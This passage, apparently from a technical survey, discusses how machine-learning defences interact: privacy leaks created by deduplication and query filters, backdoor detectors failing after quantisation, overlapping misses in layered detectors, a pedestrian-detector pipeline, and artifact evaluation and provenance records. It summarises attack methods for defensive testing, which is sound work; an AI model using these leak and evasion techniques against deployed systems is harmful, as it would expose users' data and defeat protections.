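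A tester who ran only an ordinary membership inference attack before and after adding deduplication would have concluded that the step was harmless. In a separate experiment without DP-SGD, that attack identified 6.2% of training records at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, with or without deduplication that deletes all copies. An attack designed around the deduplication step identified 99.6%.

The attacker must be able to insert records, and the strongest versions of the attack also require knowing roughly how the software recognises duplicates. A company that trains only on its own closed records is therefore much less exposed than one that collects data from the web. Skipping deduplication would also weaken privacy, because a record that appears ten times has ten times the stated ε, and Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplicating. A correct privacy guarantee for the whole system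 would have to cover the deduplication step too.

Outlier removal has the same gap, because a detector compares each record with the others, so adding one record can change which others it removes. Sharma and colleagues list outlier removal and DP-SGD as compatible, and the scores they measured may well be correct. But the stated ε applies only to the filtered images, not to everyone whose images the team collected.

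#### Leaks from filters

Some coding assistants have a filter that blocks any output matching the training data, so a passage that gets through an exact filter was not in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate that GitHub Copilot's training data ended in October 2021. In a simulation, they put 1,000 secret keys on a filter's blocklist and recovered about 90% of them through a model that had never trained on them. DP-SGD could not have prevented this because the leak came from the filter.

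Filters on incoming queries can also leak information about what other users have sent. One defence against evasion keeps a record of all users' queries and blocks new ones that closely resemble earlier ones, since attackers often send many slightly different versions of an image. Anyone can find out whether another user has sent a particular image by sending the same image and seeing if it is blocked. In a test with 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, half sent earlier, this gave the right answer every time.

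The query leak contradicts the Purdue assumption fairly directly. A model on its own does not remember other users' queries, so this leak exists only because of the defence. The leak also exposes information that none of the team's other defences was meant to protect. The deduplication leak could be described as ordinary membership inference, a known class of attack, but DP-SGD, the usual defence against that class, was already in place.

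The assumption is still reasonable for a first survey of combinations, as long as readers take "compatible" to mean compatible under the attacks tested. A tester can look for other leaks of this kind by checking, at each step of the pipeline, whether one person's record or query can change how the system treats someone else's.

### Compression after a defence

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested whether five backdoor detection methods still work after quantisation, which often cuts each weight from 32 bits to 8. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and one on German traffic signs, each with a backdoor triggered by a small white square, and ran every detector on both.

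| Precision | Backdoors detected, out of 10 tests | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 2 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 8 bits | 0 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 4 bits, simulated | 1 | 91.0% | 99.3% |

Pandey and Ye conclude that 8-bit quantisation defeats all five detectors they tested, but four of them found nothing at full precision either. The evidence for their conclusion therefore comes from one detector, Neural Cleanse, on two networks.

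For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to that class. A class with a backdoor needs an unusually small pattern. On CIFAR-10 at full precision, the pattern's size was 215.6 for the backdoored class, against a median of 282.1. At 8 bits, it was 27.9 for every class. These identical values suggest that the search failed, not that the backdoor was better hidden. The PyTorch function used to convert the model to 8 bits normally converts only the last layer of this type of network, and the converted layer does not supply the gradients that the search needs.

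Either way, a team should run the detector before compressing the model. It should also test the compressed model's behaviour, because other researchers have built backdoors that stay inactive until the model is quantised.

Missing gradients can also make a quantised model look robust to evasion, as obscured gradients did for many early defences. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) avoided this by attacking a simulated version of the quantised model that still provides gradients. They checked the results on the real model, and the two models' predictions agreed in 95% to 98% of cases.

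Their models classify brain signals. Under attack, the accuracy of one model stayed at 22% to 24% whether they left it at full precision, pruned half its weights or quantised it to 8 bits. The dataset has four classes, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model had no robustness to lose even at full precision, so this result doesn't show that compression is harmless.

Other studies of pruning have found conflicting effects on robustness. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites one in which heavily pruning the smallest weights substantially reduced robustness, and another in which removing whole structures from normally trained models improved it. The effect may depend on the kind of pruning, its timing and the training method.

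*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the harmful cases. A model is easy to compress if most of its weight is concentrated in a few neurons or directions, but those directions are also the most sensitive. Suppose a layer stretches its input by a factor of 1 in each of four directions, so that its total weight, measured as the sum of the squared factors, is 4. If the same total is concentrated in one direction, the layer stretches the input by a factor of 2 in that direction. An attacker who changes the image in that direction then gets twice the effect from a change of the same size.

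This claim applies to models that are easy to compress, whether or not anyone compresses them. In experiments by Barsbey and colleagues, the weakness persisted under adversarial training and under transfer learning, where a model trained for one task is adapted to another. A team that plans to compress an adversarially trained model should therefore measure its robust accuracy again, as well as its clean accuracy.

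*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) tests adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public benchmark, in a system that compresses each image as a JPEG. Attacks that accounted for the JPEG step lowered accuracy more than the same attacks without it. The extra loss was smaller than for ordinary models, but a published robust accuracy may still overstate how well a model would withstand attacks in a service that compresses its users' photographs.

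It may be possible to train a model to withstand compression. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) describes a method that prepares a model for both altered inputs and pruning or quantisation, and reports that models remain provably robust at various compression levels. This helps only if the people training the model know that someone will compress it later.

### Several layers against one threat

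Teams often add a second filter because the first one misses some attacks. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and expect the pair to miss 1%. The correct formula is

share missed by both = share missed by A × share of A's misses that B also misses

The pair misses 1% of attacks only if the misses are independent, meaning that B misses 10% of the attacks that get past A, the same share as it misses of all attacks. If B misses exactly the same attacks as A, the pair misses 10% and B adds nothing.

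Misses can overlap a great deal in practice. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors of altered images on CIFAR-10, so that an image had to get past all of them. They also built images to fool each detector separately and tested them on the other two. Depending on the pair of detectors, 18% to 96% of the images that fooled one also fooled the other. The table applies some of their figures to two filters that each miss 10%, but only as an illustration, because their detectors had different miss rates.

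| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% |
| 18% (lowest overlap) | 1.8% |
| 43% | 4.3% |
| 96% (highest overlap) | 9.6% |
| 100% (identical misses) | 10% |

Even the 10% in the last row is a maximum only for a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who knows about both filters can search for inputs that pass both. When He and colleagues did this with the three detectors, the average change they had to make to an image rose from 0.11 without any detector to 0.18, which was still too small for people to see. The change is measured across the whole image, and 0.18 is equivalent to less than one brightness level out of 255 for each colour value.

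They also attacked two defences whose components were meant to complement each other. The first, feature squeezing, compares the model's answers for the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. On handwritten digits, evading the combination took a change 23% larger than evading the colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, it took a smaller change than evading the colour reduction alone (0.60 against 0.95). Adding a layer should not make evasion easier, so part of the CIFAR-10 difference may come from the attack procedure. The second defence, a group of specialised classifiers, raised the necessary change by 81% on the digits, but the attack still succeeded on every image.

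These results come from small samples (100 test images, minus any the model already got wrong) and from defences that were weak individually. *ATHENA* (2020) accepts that two or three image transformations are rarely enough against every type of attacker, but argues that a large and varied set can work. It trains a separate classifier for each transformation and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote. More variety should reduce how often the classifiers fail on the same attacks, but measuring that reduction requires attacking the whole group.

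A tester can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same attacks and counting those that pass both. If none of 300 attacks passes both, the true rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1% (95% confidence). The test should also include ordinary inputs. If each filter wrongly blocks 2% of them, the pair blocks between 2% and 4%, so a second filter that adds little protection can still annoy users.

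### A pedestrian detector with four defences

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, tried to evaluate a protected pipeline as a whole. They used a model that finds pedestrians in street photographs from CityPersons, a dataset with 2,975 training and 500 validation images from German cities. It had defences at three stages:

- before training, CutMix, which pastes patches of some training images into others;
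- during training, early stopping and adversarial training;
- after training, distillation, which transfers what one model has learned to another.

The attacks were data poisoning and two evasion methods, FGSM (a single-step attack) and DeepFool (which searches for a small change in several steps). The table gives the miss rate (lower is better) for reasonably large and visible pedestrians, averaged over several permitted levels of false alarms.

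| Attack | No defence | All four defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

Testing attacks in combination is an advance on testing one risk at a time. Together, the defences reduced performance by 1.5 percentage points when there was no attack and improved it by nearly 39 under the two evasion methods combined. In another experiment, however, training with an adversarial limit of 0.02 raised the miss rate from 11.3% to 16.35%, so the defences may reduce performance on ordinary images by more than the table shows.

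To find out which defences mattered, Zhang and colleagues compared the full set with CutMix alone, distillation alone, and the two in-training defences together (early stopping and adversarial training). With 15% of the data poisoned, the miss rates were about 22% for the full set, 35% for CutMix, 40% for distillation and 30% for the in-training pair. But the in-training pair sometimes matched or beat the full set, which means that CutMix and distillation added nothing or did some harm in those cases.

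The comparison can't show which parts of the pipeline are needed, because it tests each part alone but not the full set with one part removed. If a version without distillation did just as well, the team could drop that step. The study also has no error bars, and some results look noisy. For example, the undefended model missed 42.8% of small pedestrians under FGSM but only 38.9% when the data was poisoned as well.

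The attacks were standard methods, not ones designed to defeat this set of defences, so the miss rates under attack are probably too low. The tests also left out data leakage and model theft.

Testing the complete system revealed drawbacks that a table of compatible pairs leaves out. The security measures increased the time to process an image from 39 to 47 milliseconds, which matters in a moving car. Zhang and colleagues also report that their quantised models kept 94% of their robustness, but they give no detailed results.

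### Component tests or system tests

A component test changes one thing at a time, so it can locate the cause of a loss, while a system test measures what an attacker would face, including the compression, the filters and any leaks between them. In the deduplication case, testing the training step alone would have confirmed its stated ε, and only an attack on the complete pipeline showed the problem. With the pedestrian detector, the overall miss rates looked good but did not show whether all four defences were necessary.

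Testing for a deployment decision should start with the whole system. The tester attacks the final version of the model, after every processing step, through the interface that users have. The attack should assume knowledge of all the components, and the tester can prepare it using a copy of the model with working gradients. If the attack succeeds, removing or replacing one step at a time will usually show where the weakness comes from.

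Even if the attack fails, the team has a reason to run some component tests. One strong layer may be providing all the protection, so a later change to it would leave the system almost unprotected. Researchers developing a new defence need component tests first, to find out whether it works at all.

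## Reporting and rerunning evaluations

A team that has tested its pipeline needs to record the test in enough detail for another team to repeat it and add a defence. Most of these details are in scripts and configuration files, but teams leave many of them out of the published report.

### The test record

The record below describes an invented test of two defences, a watermark and adversarial training. The left-hand column can serve as a checklist for any combined test.

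| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Threat models | Evasion: the attacker knows the model and both defences, and can change each pixel by up to 8/255. Theft: the thief copies the model file and doesn't retrain it |
| Attack settings | AutoAttack, standard version, all 10,000 test images |
| Defence settings | 100 watermark images with random labels; adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 and ten search steps, stopped early using 1,000 held-out training images |
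| Data and model | CIFAR-10, standard split; ResNet-20; hashes of the dataset and all 20 trained models |
| Versions | Code, libraries, containers, graphics card and driver |
| Seeds | 1 to 5, the same for every configuration |
| Order | Watermark images added to the data, then adversarial training |
| Wrapper | Script that converts the watermark images to NumPy arrays and appends them to the training set |
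| Thresholds, set beforehand | 2 points for clean and robust accuracy, 10 for watermark recovery |
| Failed combinations | Reverse order (watermark added by fine-tuning the finished model): out of memory in all five runs, no scores |

The results cover every metric, configuration and training run. All figures are percentages, in the order of the seeds.

| Defences | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Watermark recovery |
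|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9, 92.2, 92.0, 91.7, 92.2 | 0 in all runs | 9, 12, 10, 8, 11 |
| Watermark | 91.6, 91.9, 92.1, 91.5, 91.9 | 0 in all runs | 97, 98, 96, 97, 97 |
| Adversarial training | 79.8, 80.3, 80.1, 79.6, 80.2 | 46.2, 45.8, 46.5, 45.9, 45.6 | 10, 9, 11, 10, 10 |
| Both | 79.1, 79.5, 79.6, 78.8, 79.0 | 42.1, 41.6, 42.4, 41.9, 42.0 | 96, 97, 97, 14, 96 |

With both defences, watermark recovery averages 80%, but four models kept the watermark almost intact and one lost it, with recovery of 14%, close to what guessing would give. An owner deploys only one model, so the chance of a complete failure matters more than the average. By contrast, robust accuracy fell by about four points in every run.

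The scores for configurations without the relevant defence are useful too. They show how much watermark recovery to expect by chance, and another team needs them to calculate the factorial interaction, which is −4 points for robust accuracy.

If the first team has published its 20 trained models, another team can add pruning to this test by pruning each one and attacking the results, with no new training. The second team should first repeat the original attack on a few of the published models. Because the weights are fixed, its scores should differ from the original scores by much less than the 3% that Sharma and colleagues allow between runs.

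The record should include failed combinations, because omitting them makes defences look easier to combine than they were. It should also distinguish between combinations that crashed, those that ran but lost protection, and those that nobody tried. Sharma and colleagues store each defence's reproduction record inside its container image so that such information stays with the code.

### Artifact evaluation and badges

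Many security conferences have a committee that examines the code and data behind accepted papers and awards badges. The *Badges* page on secartifacts, a website about artifact evaluation at security conferences, defines the badges for the USENIX Security Symposium.

| Badge | What the committee checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The promised files are in permanent public storage | Whether the code works, is correct or has documentation |
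| Artifacts Functional | The documentation is sufficient, the main parts are there and the experiments run | Whether the results match the paper |
| Results Reproduced | The committee's own results support the paper's main claims, within a tolerance | Whether the original test was a good one |

None of the three requires testing a defence alongside another, or code that can be connected to a pipeline.

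The last badge also doesn't require the committee to design a stronger attack. MIMIR, a method for improving adversarial robustness, earned all three badges at the 2026 NDSS symposium, according to secartifacts' *Results*. The badges are good evidence that the code supports the paper's claims, but a practitioner still needs to check which attacks those claims cover.

#### Participation and the 2025 change

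Submitting an artifact used to be optional, and at NDSS it still is, but USENIX Security's 2026 rules require it. The symposium accepts a paper only if the committee can verify that its artifacts are available. Authors who can't share something must justify this when they submit the paper, and the reviewers can reject the justification. The files must be in a permanent archive such as Zenodo, so a GitHub page is no longer enough. The two artifact badges other than the one for availability remain optional.

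The figures below come from *Security Conferences*, a page of artifact evaluation statistics.

| Conference | Artifacts evaluated | Functional | Reproduced | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 | 70% |
| USENIX Security 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 | 38% |
| NDSS 2024 | 38 | 36 | 26 | 68% |
| NDSS 2025 | 63 | 59 | 45 | 71% |
| NDSS 2026 | 114 | 97 | 70 | 61% |

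The number of reproduced artifacts at USENIX Security rose by half in 2025, but their share of the total nearly halved. The lower share doesn't mean that code got worse, because every paper now had to pass the availability check, and the total included many papers whose authors may never have asked for the other badges. A missing badge is therefore not evidence of a failed test. At the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where authors also choose which badges to seek, 37 artifacts earned the reproduction badge and 56 the availability badge, according to secartifacts.

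It is less clear whether such policies make researchers share more. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* calls mandates the strongest lever and says that participation more than doubled in one year. In *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to find artifact links in nearly 9,000 papers published at the four leading conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily over that time. Recent policy changes coincided with a clear move to more stable hosting, but not consistently with increases in sharing.

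The two findings are compatible because ReproDB counts artifacts that went through evaluation, while Vansteenhuyse and colleagues count links in papers. A mandate can bring in many authors who would have put their code online anyway. Better hosting still helps, given how many links stop working.

Evidence that evaluation improves the code itself is mixed. Olszewski and colleagues (2025) compared two conferences that had evaluation committees with two that did not. At ACSAC, over 90% of artifacts went through the committee, and those that did were more likely to run. At WiSec, the other conference with a committee, artifacts were roughly as good as those at the two conferences without one. The ACSAC result may partly reflect who took part, since researchers with working code have more reason to submit it.

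#### After the badge

A badge reflects an artifact's condition when it was evaluated, and attempts to reuse the artifact can still fail later. In the reuse study described by ISI, about 12% of 97 artifacts with top badges were missing or incomplete. Another 23 needed hardware or software that the researchers didn't expect most people to have, which is not necessarily a fault. Of the remaining 62, 43 ran within an hour, but only 23 took less than ten minutes of active work. Three artifacts that had worked during the evaluation were unusable four months later.

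Evaluators check whether an artifact's code runs and reproduces the results, but they largely overlook its security (Rani, 2026). Sharma and colleagues also leave attacks through compromised research code out of scope. A team that downloads defences from several research groups therefore has to check their security itself.

### What a container preserves

A container preserves the libraries that old code needs to run, but it also preserves mistakes. Getting the same result again in an identical container is therefore weak evidence that the result is correct. Running a different implementation of the attack on the saved model is a better check.

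Containers also do little to make code adaptable. A program may hard-code the number of classes or the image size in dozens of lines, and putting it in a container doesn't change them. According to *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, 38% of artifacts used more than one packaging method, so someone who wants to modify an artifact may need to understand several tools.

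The same container can give a different result when rerun if it downloads files that have since changed. *Secure code development for AI Systems*, a chapter from a course on AI and personal data, warns that some libraries automatically download model weights or datasets. Running the container without internet access is a simple test for this. The chapter also notes that fixing library versions helps reproducibility but means missing security updates, which is another reason to keep old research containers away from production systems.

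*Living Artifacts* (Mirkovic and Balenson, 2026) argues that artifact evaluation has improved the availability and quality of artifacts but has not yet increased their reuse. It proposes keeping the published version unchanged and letting other researchers maintain and extend linked copies on shared infrastructure. This would suit defences well, because a tester could reproduce the original score with the published version and use a maintained copy in a new pipeline, as long as the tester reports which version produced which result. However, someone would have to pay for the infrastructure and maintain the copies, and academic careers offer little reward for either.

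### Signatures, provenance and bills of materials

A published score is useful only if readers know which model was tested. A hash in the test record identifies the model file, but anyone who can edit both could replace the file and update the hash to match. The team can make this harder by digitally signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file has not changed since.

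Build provenance is a signed statement of the code, inputs and system that produced a file. An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a system's parts, such as its models, datasets and software libraries. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software inventories, have fields for models and datasets.

*Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), discusses extending several of the foundation's tools for ordinary software to machine learning. These include Sigstore, a set of tools for signing files, and SLSA, a framework for protecting and documenting the steps that produce those files.

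For the sample test, these records would work together as follows:

1. The signed test record links a robust accuracy of 42.1% to the hash of one model.
2. The provenance statement links that model to the hashes of the watermarked dataset and the training container.
3. The bill of materials lists the libraries in the container.

If a bug later turns up in one of those libraries, the team can search its bills of materials for affected models and see which scores to check. The team can also compare hashes to avoid the common mistake of applying a score to a file that wasn't tested. For example, if it tests a 32-bit model and deploys an 8-bit version, the two files have different hashes.

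None of this shows that a defence works. A model with a backdoor can have a valid signature, and a provenance statement can accurately list a poisoned dataset. A bill of materials is only as complete as the information its maker put in. An outsider usually cannot confirm a model's provenance by retraining it, because small differences in computation lead to different weights and therefore a different hash. If a model is available only as an online service, users have no file to check.

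### When to test again

Pipelines often change without anyone deciding to rerun the tests. The OpenSSF guide describes continuous training, in which new data automatically triggers another round of data preparation, training, validation and deployment. Each round produces a model whose defences nobody has tested. In the sample record, one of five training runs lost the watermark. At that rate, a team that retrains weekly could expect to deploy an unmarked model about once every five weeks.

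| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Retraining, with or without new data | The regression set, on the new model |
| Deletion of someone's records and retraining | The regression set and a membership inference attack on those records |
| A defence added, removed, moved or given new settings | The full set |
| Fine-tuning, pruning or quantisation | The full set, on the final file |
| New filter or user interface | Attacks through the interface, including tests for leaks |
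| Library, driver or hardware update | The regression set |
| New attack, or a more capable attacker | The new attack on the existing model |

The last change, the publication of a new attack, is easy to overlook because the pipeline itself stays the same, but it can make even a recent robust accuracy result obsolete.

A regression set is a small group of tests that the team runs at every release. For the sample pipeline, it could include clean accuracy, recovery of the 100 watermark images, and AutoAttack on 500 randomly chosen test images instead of 10,000, which takes about a twentieth of the time. It should also contain any attack that has succeeded against an earlier version.

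Suppose the last full test gave a robust accuracy of 42%, and the team blocks any release that scores below 37% on the 500 images. If nothing has changed, random variation in the choice of images will block about 1% of releases. If robust accuracy has really fallen to 32%, the test will detect it 99% of the time. But it will detect a fall to 39% only about 18% of the time. (These figures ignore variation between training runs.)

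The small test therefore catches broken defences well but is poor at detecting gradual decline. It should always compare a release with the last full test, not with the previous release. Otherwise, robust accuracy could fall by a point each time without any release failing. Finding smaller losses requires the full set. For a model that changes often, running it every three months is a sensible starting point, with an extra run after any change marked in the table as needing one.

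### Legal and official requirements

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers robustness and cybersecurity. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, their providers will need measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no minimum score and does not require anyone to test these defences together.

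Article 9, on risk management, comes closer by requiring providers to consider possible interactions when they apply the Act's requirements in combination, and to test against predefined metrics and thresholds. Combined testing would be a natural way to show that they have considered interactions, but the article does not specify a method. Substantially modifying a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, so some of the technical triggers in the table may also be legal ones.

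NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends evaluating and documenting a system's security and resilience, and warns that addressing each aspect of trustworthiness separately does not make a system trustworthy. The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 (TS 104 223), which cover security testing before release and again after a major update. Neither document requires testing defences in combination, so a team could follow both and still miss a conflict between two of its defences.

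### Cost, confidentiality and help to attackers

Good records take time, and training everything five times is impractical for the largest models. But many of the fields in the sample record take almost no effort to fill in, because the software already stores the seeds, versions and individual scores. Packaging code for other people to use takes much more work. As a compromise, USENIX requires only the availability check and leaves the more demanding ones optional. A team that can train only once should report the result as one run and repeat the steps that need less compute, such as the attack.

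Companies may object that their models and data are confidential. USENIX lets authors share the rest of an artifact when one part is proprietary, and put sensitive files in a restricted-access archive. Its reviewers must keep artifacts confidential and delete them afterwards, so even a private artifact can earn the functional and reproduction badges. The course chapter on secure code describes having one team write the software using synthetic data and a second team run it on the real data in a protected environment. An outside tester could similarly send an attack program and get back only the scores. These arrangements give readers more reason to trust a result, but they don't let other researchers build on it.

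The most serious objection to detailed reporting is that it helps attackers by listing the defences, their settings and the combinations that fail. The usual reply is that a good defence should withstand an attacker who knows how it works, and that hiding the details mostly prevents honest testers from finding its flaws. This reply is convincing for a published method, but less so for a system already in use with a weakness its owner hasn't repaired. USENIX accepts that some artifacts, such as exploits for unknown vulnerabilities, should stay private.

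Some defences also depend on secrets. If the owner in the sample test published the 100 watermark images, a thief could retrain the stolen model to remove the watermark. The owner can instead publish the method for making the images and a hash of the originals. Another team could then replicate the test with 100 images of its own, and the owner could later use the hash to prove which images were the originals.
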